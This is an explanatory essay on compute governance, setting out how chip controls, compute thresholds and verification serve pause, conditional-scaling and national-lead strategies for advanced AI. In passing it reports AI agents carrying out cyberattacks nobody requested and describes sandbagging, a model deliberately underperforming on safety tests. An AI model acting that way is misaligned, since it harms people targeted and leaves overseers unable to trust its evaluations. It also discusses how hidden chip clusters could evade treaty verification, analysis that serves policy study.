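# Compute governance as common ground between pause, conditional-scaling and national-lead strategies for AI

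## Computing power as a point of control, and three strategies for advanced AI

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the processing power that AI systems need. In this field, "compute" means both this power and the chips that supply it. Governments already do this. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and several governments fund their own national computing centres. Many researchers and campaigners want to go further, but they disagree sharply about where AI should be heading. Some want to halt the development of more capable systems, some would let it continue under safety conditions, and some mainly want the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China.

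### Chips, training runs and data centres

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which consists of enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions done at the same time. The usual kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw images on screens. Researchers began using GPUs for neural networks around 2010 to 2012, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) traces the present era of AI to that change. The paper, by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, makes the fullest case for governing compute.

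A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In a training run, software feeds the network data (much of it text from the internet), compares its predictions with the right answers, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. A run takes weeks or months. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and people in the field compare training runs by their total FLOP. The developer can then copy the trained model and use it. Running the model, or "inference", means passing a user's request through the finished weights to get an answer.

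Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together, while a single copy of the finished model may need only a few dozen. But a popular model has millions of users, so running models (inference) takes more compute in total than training them. Amazon's cloud division once estimated that inference made up 90% of its AI workload, and Google put the share at 60% of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021. The same chips can do both jobs, so heavy use of AI chips in a data center doesn't prove that anyone is training a model there.

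These buildings, called data centres, are industrial sites that house the chips and supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. Sastry and colleagues describe a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips, announced in 2023, that would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres that year were in the largest class, above roughly 100 megawatts. Companies have since built far bigger ones. Most AI developers rent their compute from a cloud provider, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market outside China.

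### Why compute looks governable

The case for compute governance rests on the claims that compute largely determines what the strongest AI systems can do and that outsiders can see and control it.

The evidence that compute matters comes mainly from "scaling laws", which describe how a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute grows. In simplified form, the error is proportional to C^(−b), where C is compute and b is a small positive number, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same percentage. The laws predict this average error well but are much less reliable for particular skills, which can appear suddenly. Developers have still invested heavily based on them. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010, a 350-million-fold increase in thirteen years. Chip performance per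 dollar doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from spending more on chips.

The same paper supports the claim about control by comparing compute with the other ingredients of AI and with the finished model. Its ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
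| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because large data centres are hard to hide. They cover the area of several football fields, need permits and grid connections, and show up on satellite images. A determined government could still build one underground, at extra expense. Satellite images also do not show what the chips are computing, or even whether the site is used for AI.

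Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Two people cannot use the same processing power at the same moment, whereas published data and algorithms are easy to copy. In the 1970s, for example, the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is also easy to count, unlike the talent of a company's engineers. The total for a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed achieved in practice, times the length of the run. A developer that runs 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% of that speed can carry out about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A regulator who knows what hardware a company owns can therefore work out the largest model it could train by a given date.

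Finally, very few companies can make the chips. The American company Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that gives much the same reasons for focusing on compute. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

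Some of these figures are several years old. Google and Amazon now produce growing numbers of chips they designed themselves, and China is trying to build its own supply chain. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by the Chinese firm Huawei at only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It adds that China lacks the ultraviolet machines and cannot make, at scale, the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for tighter controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But if the figures are even roughly right, the power to withhold advanced chips still lies with the United States and a handful of its partners. The UN board notes that compute is "contested" as a basis for international verification because some countries already use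 it against others.

Most product regulation deals with harmful use, but Sastry and colleagues justify intervening before a model exists on the grounds that a finished model is much harder to control. A copy runs on relatively little hardware, thieves can steal the weights, and a developer may publish them. Some dangers could also arise inside the company before any release. The training run is the last point at which a dangerous model still depends on a large, visible and expensive installation.

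The argument has weaknesses. Compute is only a proxy for capability, and better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute, so any fixed compute threshold goes out of date. A small specialised model, in biology for instance, might be dangerous but use too little compute for any regulator to notice. Detection also becomes harder if developers learn to train large models across many scattered sites.

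Proposals for using compute fall into four groups:

- A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies, and when governments use it as a ceiling that forbids larger training runs it becomes a compute cap.
- Chip tracking covers export controls, which require a government licence to send advanced chips to certain countries or users, together with registers of chips and location verification, meaning any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is.
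- Know-your-customer (KYC) rules oblige cloud providers to identify who rents large amounts of compute.
- Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in a chip or its firmware that report on, limit or authorise its use.

Export controls have been in force for years, while much of the hardware is still being designed. The UN board found that expert views on hardware verification between rival states ranged from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues more broadly that existing policy instruments assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it.

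### Three strategies

Suppose a laboratory has the chips, data and money for a training run far larger than any before it, and plans to start next month. What should happen?

The pause strategy would halt development of more capable AI at every laboratory, by international agreement, until someone can make it safe. Its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, offers governments a model text, though its drafters call their numerical limits guesses. A similar treaty text, quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), would bar states from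 developing superintelligence and from permitting work that would "materially advance" toward it. The same paper argues that even if superintelligence would be catastrophic, it does not follow that a treaty is the best way to prevent it or that the treaty must come now, and that Yudkowsky and Soares's book defends those two steps far less fully than the claim of catastrophe.

Advocates of a pause also disagree about who should stop first. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but has criticised campaigners who mainly urge individual companies to stop on their own and raise the alarm, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). Mowshowitz sides with the campaigners. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one company stops and then resumes if nobody follows. A company can do that without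 any control over chips, but a global pause needs compute governance because each government will want proof that the others have stopped too.

Under conditional scaling, a training run may proceed only if the laboratory has the protections needed for a model of that power. Anthropic gave this idea its most influential form in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of capability, matched each with required protections, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. GovAI counts such company frameworks among the foundations of California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Compute can help decide which models deserve scrutiny. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory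 outside testing for models above a compute threshold and government power to block unsafe releases, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026).

Holders of the national-lead strategy would first ask whose laboratory it is. If it is American or allied, they would normally let the run go ahead, because they see falling behind as a danger in itself. If it is Chinese, they would aim to keep it from ever getting enough chips. Successive American administrations have acted on this reasoning through export controls. Anthropic argues for the strategy in detail in its 2026 policy paper, claiming that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they close the loopholes. Part of the argument is that a comfortable lead would leave more time for caution, since companies in a close race feel pressure to cut corners on safety.

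Much of the disagreement is about how hard it will be to make powerful AI do what its makers intend, and how soon such AI will arrive. People who expect current methods to fail to solve the technical problem will lean towards a pause. Those who expect steady work to solve it years before powerful AI arrives have reason to prefer conditional scaling. The case for a national lead is strongest for those who think the problem is manageable, powerful AI will arrive soon and rivals will not agree to stop. The disagreement also depends on how people view the Chinese government and whether they think a race can be avoided.

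### Positions that mix the strategies

Many people and companies hold parts of more than one of these strategies. Anthropic, which appears in two of the descriptions above, is the clearest case. In February 2026 it rewrote its scaling policy and gave up the commitment to pause regardless of what others did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The company's promise to delay a highly capable model now depends partly on its competitors. It applies when Anthropic has a significant lead, for as long as the lead lasts, or when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have catastrophic risk under control and its own protections fall short of theirs. According to Anthropic (2026), a later revision made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever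 it sees fit.

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of AI agents had that summer carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount the same events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. Amodei's remedy was milder than theirs. Companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a wider agreement. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX both responded favourably, but objects that the company winning the race should not set its speed.

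Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that by late November Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei distinguishes this kind of delay from a much larger international pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. His essay therefore combines a slowdown, a set of safety conditions and a plan to keep chips from a rival.

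The same instruments can serve different strategies. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that a cloud provider able to enforce a state's export controls could, under different governance, monitor a shared pool of compute. Sastry and colleagues agree that chips are a good place to act, but they say they differ significantly over which of the proposals they collected, if any, would be desirable. Those proposals include changing the overall pace of AI progress and redistributing AI development between countries. For the political scientist Peter Haas, a network of experts counts as an "epistemic community" only if it has, among other things, a common policy enterprise. If one person wants a register of chips to verify a halt, another to trigger safety duties and a third to keep the chips out of China, they share an instrument but may not share a policy.

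## Why a pause requires verification

The argument for verifying a pause by controlling chips runs as follows:

1. A halt will hold only if each party can see that the others are complying.
2. Developing dangerous AI takes a great deal of compute.
3. Inspectors can find and count large stocks of compute.
4. Counting chips is therefore a way to verify a halt.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) based its model treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, on this reasoning. Every step is open to a serious objection. MIRI usually answers by adding another obligation, so the treaty controls much more than chips.

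### Why a promise is not enough

A country that stops alone gains little time. MIRI's drafters estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A pause agreement therefore has to cover every capable country, including those that distrust each other. The drafters expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

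A pause requires verification because governments may doubt that superintelligence would kill everyone, or doubt that their rivals believe it would. A leader who put the risk at 10% might still think a secret project worth the gamble, and a rival who suspected this would have a reason to start one first. The drafters partly accept the argument that nobody would cheat because winning the race would be fatal too, and they call the incentive to defect illusory. But that argument applies only to governments that are sure of the danger and sure that their rivals are as well.

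Detecting a violation also does not stop it. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite United Nations sanctions. MIRI's draft therefore authorises sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes against any country developing superintelligence, whether or not it has signed. This raises the standard for verification, because a false alarm could start a war.

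Earlier proposals gave verification less attention. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulation of those above 10^21. Governments would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate later about an international agency to check the reports. Miotti recognised that the checks would have to reveal secret sites but did not explain how they would do so. His ban also covered possession and use, whereas MIRI would let people keep running existing large models.

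### The limits on training

The MIRI draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

For a run in the middle band, the developer must give inspectors supervised access to its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts. According to the drafters' commentary, this band requires reporting but not approval, which contradicts the article. A technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also exempt safer work, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the ban threshold.

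The ban's compute threshold is lower than what companies were already using for training in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the drafters count between 50 and 100 models above the threshold by mid-2025. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they set the threshold low to leave a margin for error. Further training has a separate limit because developers have published many of the larger models and cannot recall them.

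### Gathering and inspecting the chips

Inspectors need to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. The draft measures hardware against Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that can perform 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

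Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters would move their chips to shared sites and use them remotely. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre and certify the destruction of old ones. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

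The drafters' timetable extends past their deadline. Authorities would be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but finding the smallest clusters would take two years.

Even a perfect chip register would show only how much computing a country could do. The same chips can train models or run them, so counting chips cannot by itself verify that training has stopped. MIRI proposes permanent on-site monitoring, with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check that the results match. If inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing, the proposal would require the operator to switch them off.

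Inspectors could also require slow cables between chips, since training in 2025 needed much faster connections than running a finished model. This safeguard may not last. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites research in which Google DeepMind trained models over connections a hundred times slower than before, with comparable results.

The draft allows "challenge inspections" of suspected secret sites. The host country must give access within 24 hours and accept up to 20 of these visits a year. But each visit needs the unanimous approval of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services, on whistleblowers (to whom the draft offers asylum) and on what it could infer from the refusal. Foreign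 inspectors might also get less access to military and intelligence data centres. The drafters worry that this would look unfair, and it would also give a government an obvious place to cheat.

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, put more weight on prevention. Their "Compute Pause Button" combines limits built into chips, tracking of chips and cloud customers, and legal controls on production and exports. A chip might, for example, stop working once it had done its licensed amount of computation. They don't propose a compute ceiling, and mention 10^25 FLOP only as an example from other proposals. They still want audits and inspections, because enforcement without verification "invites covert circumvention". A developer could split a large run into many small ones, each within its chip's limit. They also acknowledge that the most tamper-resistant hardware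 needs years of further research.

### Why the draft also limits research

Dangerous AI will need less compute as algorithms improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 10^22 in a little over four years and could be trained without anyone's permission. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. An approach other than today's neural networks might need far less compute from the start.

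The draft therefore restricts research into:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI
- training spread across many sites
- alternatives to machine learning
- more powerful or efficient AI chips

An international office would decide which of this work to monitor and which to ban. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

To enforce the restrictions, officials could interview researchers, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The drafters consider this feasible because so few people do the work. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But they concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue an alternative approach unnoticed. Counting chips would not help detect such a group, and tracking scientists is much more intrusive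 than inspecting buildings. In a later version of the paper, presented at a 2026 conference, the drafters call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but say it is unfortunately necessary here.

A harder problem is that existing models might help to build their successors. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to superintelligence. It warns that once AI can do a large share of AI research, governments would also have to control what finished models do. Verifying this would be more intrusive than verifying limits on training, and might be impossible. Thirteen months later, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If he is right, a treaty that mainly limits training may already be too late to work as intended.

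### How many chips could stay hidden

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying AI agreements. It divides the work into monitoring declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten judge the first two technically feasible, even if the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Authorities can cut the power to a declared site, and so few companies make advanced chips that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They do not consider law, commerce or sovereignty, or examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

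Finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail, and the proposals give it less attention than they give to monitoring declared chips. The tables list no detection measures for the Compute Pause Button, although its text briefly mentions satellites and energy monitoring.

Using sales records and other public sources, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located facilities holding only 15% of the total. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million chips to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for. MIRI separately estimates that between 100,000 and one million H100s have been smuggled into China.

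Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building its size. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooling found on hospitals and hotels, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, but the sample included only four of those. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

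These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. MIRI suggests looking for unusual power use, which might mean visiting every aluminium smelter to confirm that it still operates as one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines underwater sites as a possible means of concealment, whose detectability nobody had seriously investigated before.

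### How accurate a chip count must be

How much these gaps matter depends on what the missing chips could do. A compute cap converts into chip-days, the number of chips multiplied by the days they run:

chip-days = cap ÷ (operations per second × utilisation × 86,400)

An H100 working with 8-bit numbers can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. Utilisation is the share of this top speed that the chip achieves in practice. At 50% utilisation, which MIRI considers realistic but optimistic, an H100 completes about 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day, so reaching MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would take about 11,700 chip-days. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, it would take about 29,200, so these technical assumptions alone change the figure by a factor of 2.5.

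The table uses the 8-bit figures. It includes a cap of 10^27 FLOP because two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the limit there.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 117 days |

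Suppose inspectors can expect to find any secret cluster within a year. The most chips they can safely miss is then the number of chip-days needed to reach the cap, divided by 365. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, that is 32 chips. If all of the world's 20.2 million chips were H100s, this would be an error of less than two in a million, and no realistic count could be that accurate. For a cap of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could miss 32,000 chips, or about one in 630. Finding secret clusters within a month would raise both numbers twelvefold. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so inspectors could miss fewer of them.

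The million chips that might remain unaccounted for are about 5% of the total, and about thirty times as many as the higher cap can tolerate. A violator would still have to gather tens of thousands of them at one site or link them across several. A site that large would probably be visible from space unless its owner had taken care to hide it. Verification at 10^27 FLOP would probably catch a careless violator but might miss a determined government.

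MIRI's lower cap cannot be fully verified, but it may not need to be. A secret cluster of 32 chips running for a year would train a model with less compute than DeepSeek-V3 used. That would break the treaty without endangering anyone, as long as dangerous abilities still required far more compute. Nobody knows how much more, and the margin shrinks as methods improve. If the danger began at 10^27 FLOP and the requirement fell threefold a year, the tolerable number of hidden chips would drop from 32,000 to below 10,000 in about thirteen months. Satellites would then start to miss clusters large enough to be dangerous. Counting chips can therefore support a long pause only if the limits on research also work.

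### The path to adoption and its price

MIRI does not expect governments to sign such a treaty soon, and the draft describes a gradual route to it. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking their own chips. They would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems each year and announce large training runs in advance. After that, they would negotiate binding limits and jointly test the inspection methods. The full agreement would take effect only after these steps, and other countries would then be pressed to join. The drafters think the pause could last for decades.

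Moving gradually would delay the halt, and the drafters argue that delay lets chips spread, gives governments time to build secret facilities and allows models to become more dangerous. But the early steps would be useful even without a treaty, and they would show whether the inspection methods work before either country had to rely on them.

The conference version is more open than the original about what the United States would lose. It says the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", forgoes useful capabilities, risks exposing secrets to inspectors and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. The drafters accept these losses because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous. They also acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. That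 possibility is a strong reason not to sign for an American government that sees its lead as its main protection.

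## Why conditional scaling requires triggers

A pause holds every developer below one fixed limit, while conditional scaling lets developers continue under certain conditions. When a model reaches a specified threshold, its developer must stop unless it has certain protections in place. For example, if a model could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, its developer might have to secure the weights against theft and block dangerous requests before training anything stronger.

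Conditional scaling depends on how its triggers are defined. A rule that took effect "once the model is dangerous" would leave that decision to the company it was supposed to restrain, and a company under commercial pressure has reason to decide that the danger is still some way off. The trigger therefore has to be an event that outsiders can check. It also has to come early, because a duty to guard the model's weights is useless after someone has stolen them.

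### What to measure

Regulators cannot measure the risk of advanced AI directly. Its record of accidents and misuse is too short, so risk estimates rest largely on expert judgement. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) compares measures that could be used in place of risk. One is "effective compute", the amount of training compute that older algorithms would have needed to reach the same performance.

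| | Training compute | Tests of capability | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Crudely | Better, but imperfectly | Depends on the performance measure |
| Easy to measure | Yes | No | No |
| Hard to game | Yes | No | Depends on the performance measure |
| Known before training | Yes | No | No |
| Outsiders can check it | Yes | With difficulty | With difficulty |

Training compute does worst on the first row, which matters most. It is an imperfect guide to ability, which is an imperfect guide to risk, so Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy". They favour it for one purpose because a company has to plan a large run and can report its size before there is a model to test. A threshold also spares small developers, because large runs are expensive. By their optimistic 2024 estimate, renting the chips cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million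 for 10^26.

They conclude that compute should determine which models get a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine which safeguards they need. A regulator could require some precautions, such as good security, as soon as a training run crosses the compute threshold, provided the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks first whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does.

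### Calculating training compute

The usual estimate for a large language model is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (mostly weights) and D is the number of training tokens, which are words and word fragments. The 6 counts the operations for each parameter on each token. Making a prediction takes 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, 4.

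A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This run crosses a threshold of 10^25 but reaches just over a third of a threshold of 10^26. The developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to cross the higher threshold. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was close to this example in size and amount of training data.

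The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so P should count only those. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

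A regulator can check the result against the developer's hardware. About 16,000 H100s working at 40% of their 16-bit speed would complete the example in 66 days.

Which computing counts as training is less obvious. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally include all computing that adds to the model's abilities. This includes fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and generating training text that the public cannot access, even if the developer later discards it. Generating a token takes only the first 2 of the 6 operations, so using a model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens of private training text would add 8 × 10^24 FLOP to the total in the example. Developers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of an older model from which the new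 one learns. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure.

### The thresholds now in law

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it sets off | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, reduction of serious risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB-53 | 10^26 operations | Public report at release and incident reports; for developers with revenue above $500 million, also a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
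| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar duties for large developers, with incident reports within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |

The executive order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the first of these rules to take effect. Its general threshold was higher than the models of the time reached, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it. The order also covered owners of large computing clusters. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with the same threshold, in 2024. SB 53, which became law a year later, mainly requires developers to provide information and does not require approval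 before training or release.

The European procedure starts earliest. Developers must estimate their total compute before the main training run begins. If they expect to cross 10^25, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, which then presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer can contest this by showing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, but must supply the evidence and carry out the duties in the meantime. Promising good safeguards does not help, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

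Developers outside Europe have to comply if they put a model on the European market. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even a model kept inside a company may fall under the Act. In 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the law but not these duties. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

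These are real powers, but few people are available to use them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Detailed technical standards are also missing. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, updated that month, reports that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models and was pointing companies to a code of practice instead.

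All these laws rely on companies to report their own compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the figures or detect a run that a developer has failed to declare.

### A treaty that examines before it stops

A law that requires reports and safety work does not settle what happens when the work goes badly. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that would. Compute decides whose models governments examine, and the examination decides whether development may continue. It would work as follows:

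1. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set a compute threshold and revise it as methods improve.
2. Above the threshold, public auditors test each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Other auditors check the developer's security and management.
3. The institutes may also ask for a safety case, in which the developer sets out evidence that the risks stay below stated levels.
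4. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the government concerned must make sure that development pauses.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it could work only if the United States and China both joined. Scholefield and colleagues do not specify the number in the first step. Several other proposals would let a joint international laboratory build models that private companies may not, but this one has no such exemption.

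The second step is the difficult one because testing is still immature. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's score, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might do harm. The UK's institute has warned that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

This makes the burden of proof very important, and Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about who should bear it. Righetti, one of the researchers they cite, points out that a model which fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes may still be harmless, because answering questions about biology doesn't mean it can help a novice build a weapon. He wants tests that would persuade politicians to act, such as a controlled trial of whether novices get further with the model than without it. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil would instead make developers produce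 positive evidence of safety. The treaty leans towards the second view, since the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. While the tests remain inconclusive, regulators will rarely stop anything if they have to prove danger, and developers will often be unable to proceed if they have to prove safety.

### Why companies turned to capability thresholds

Company frameworks similarly use compute to decide when to test a model, and the test results to decide which safeguards it needs. The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, in 2023, required the company to test a model again each time its effective compute had grown fourfold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, with tests at every twofold and sixfold increase, respectively. In all three, the thresholds for new safeguards were based on a model's abilities, such as giving real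 help with a biological weapon.

A company has good reasons to tie safeguards to a model's tested capabilities rather than to its training compute. The company has the model and can test it at any time. It also knows about its own unpublished algorithmic improvements, which make raw FLOP a poor guide to the model's capabilities. And strong safeguards are expensive, so a company does not want to apply them merely because a model is large.

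The drawback is that nobody may be able to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a higher level of protection because it could no longer rule out that the model needed it, though it had not established that it did. A less cautious company could have looked at the same unclear result and decided that the protection was unnecessary. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can choose convenient tests, and that a model might deliberately do badly on them, which researchers call "sandbagging".

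In its February 2026 revision, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, and any delay it promises now depends partly on its competitors. Outsiders could in principle have checked the old condition using the company's test results and a security audit. To check the new conditions, they would also need to know how far ahead Anthropic is and how safe its rivals' unreleased models are, which is much harder to establish.

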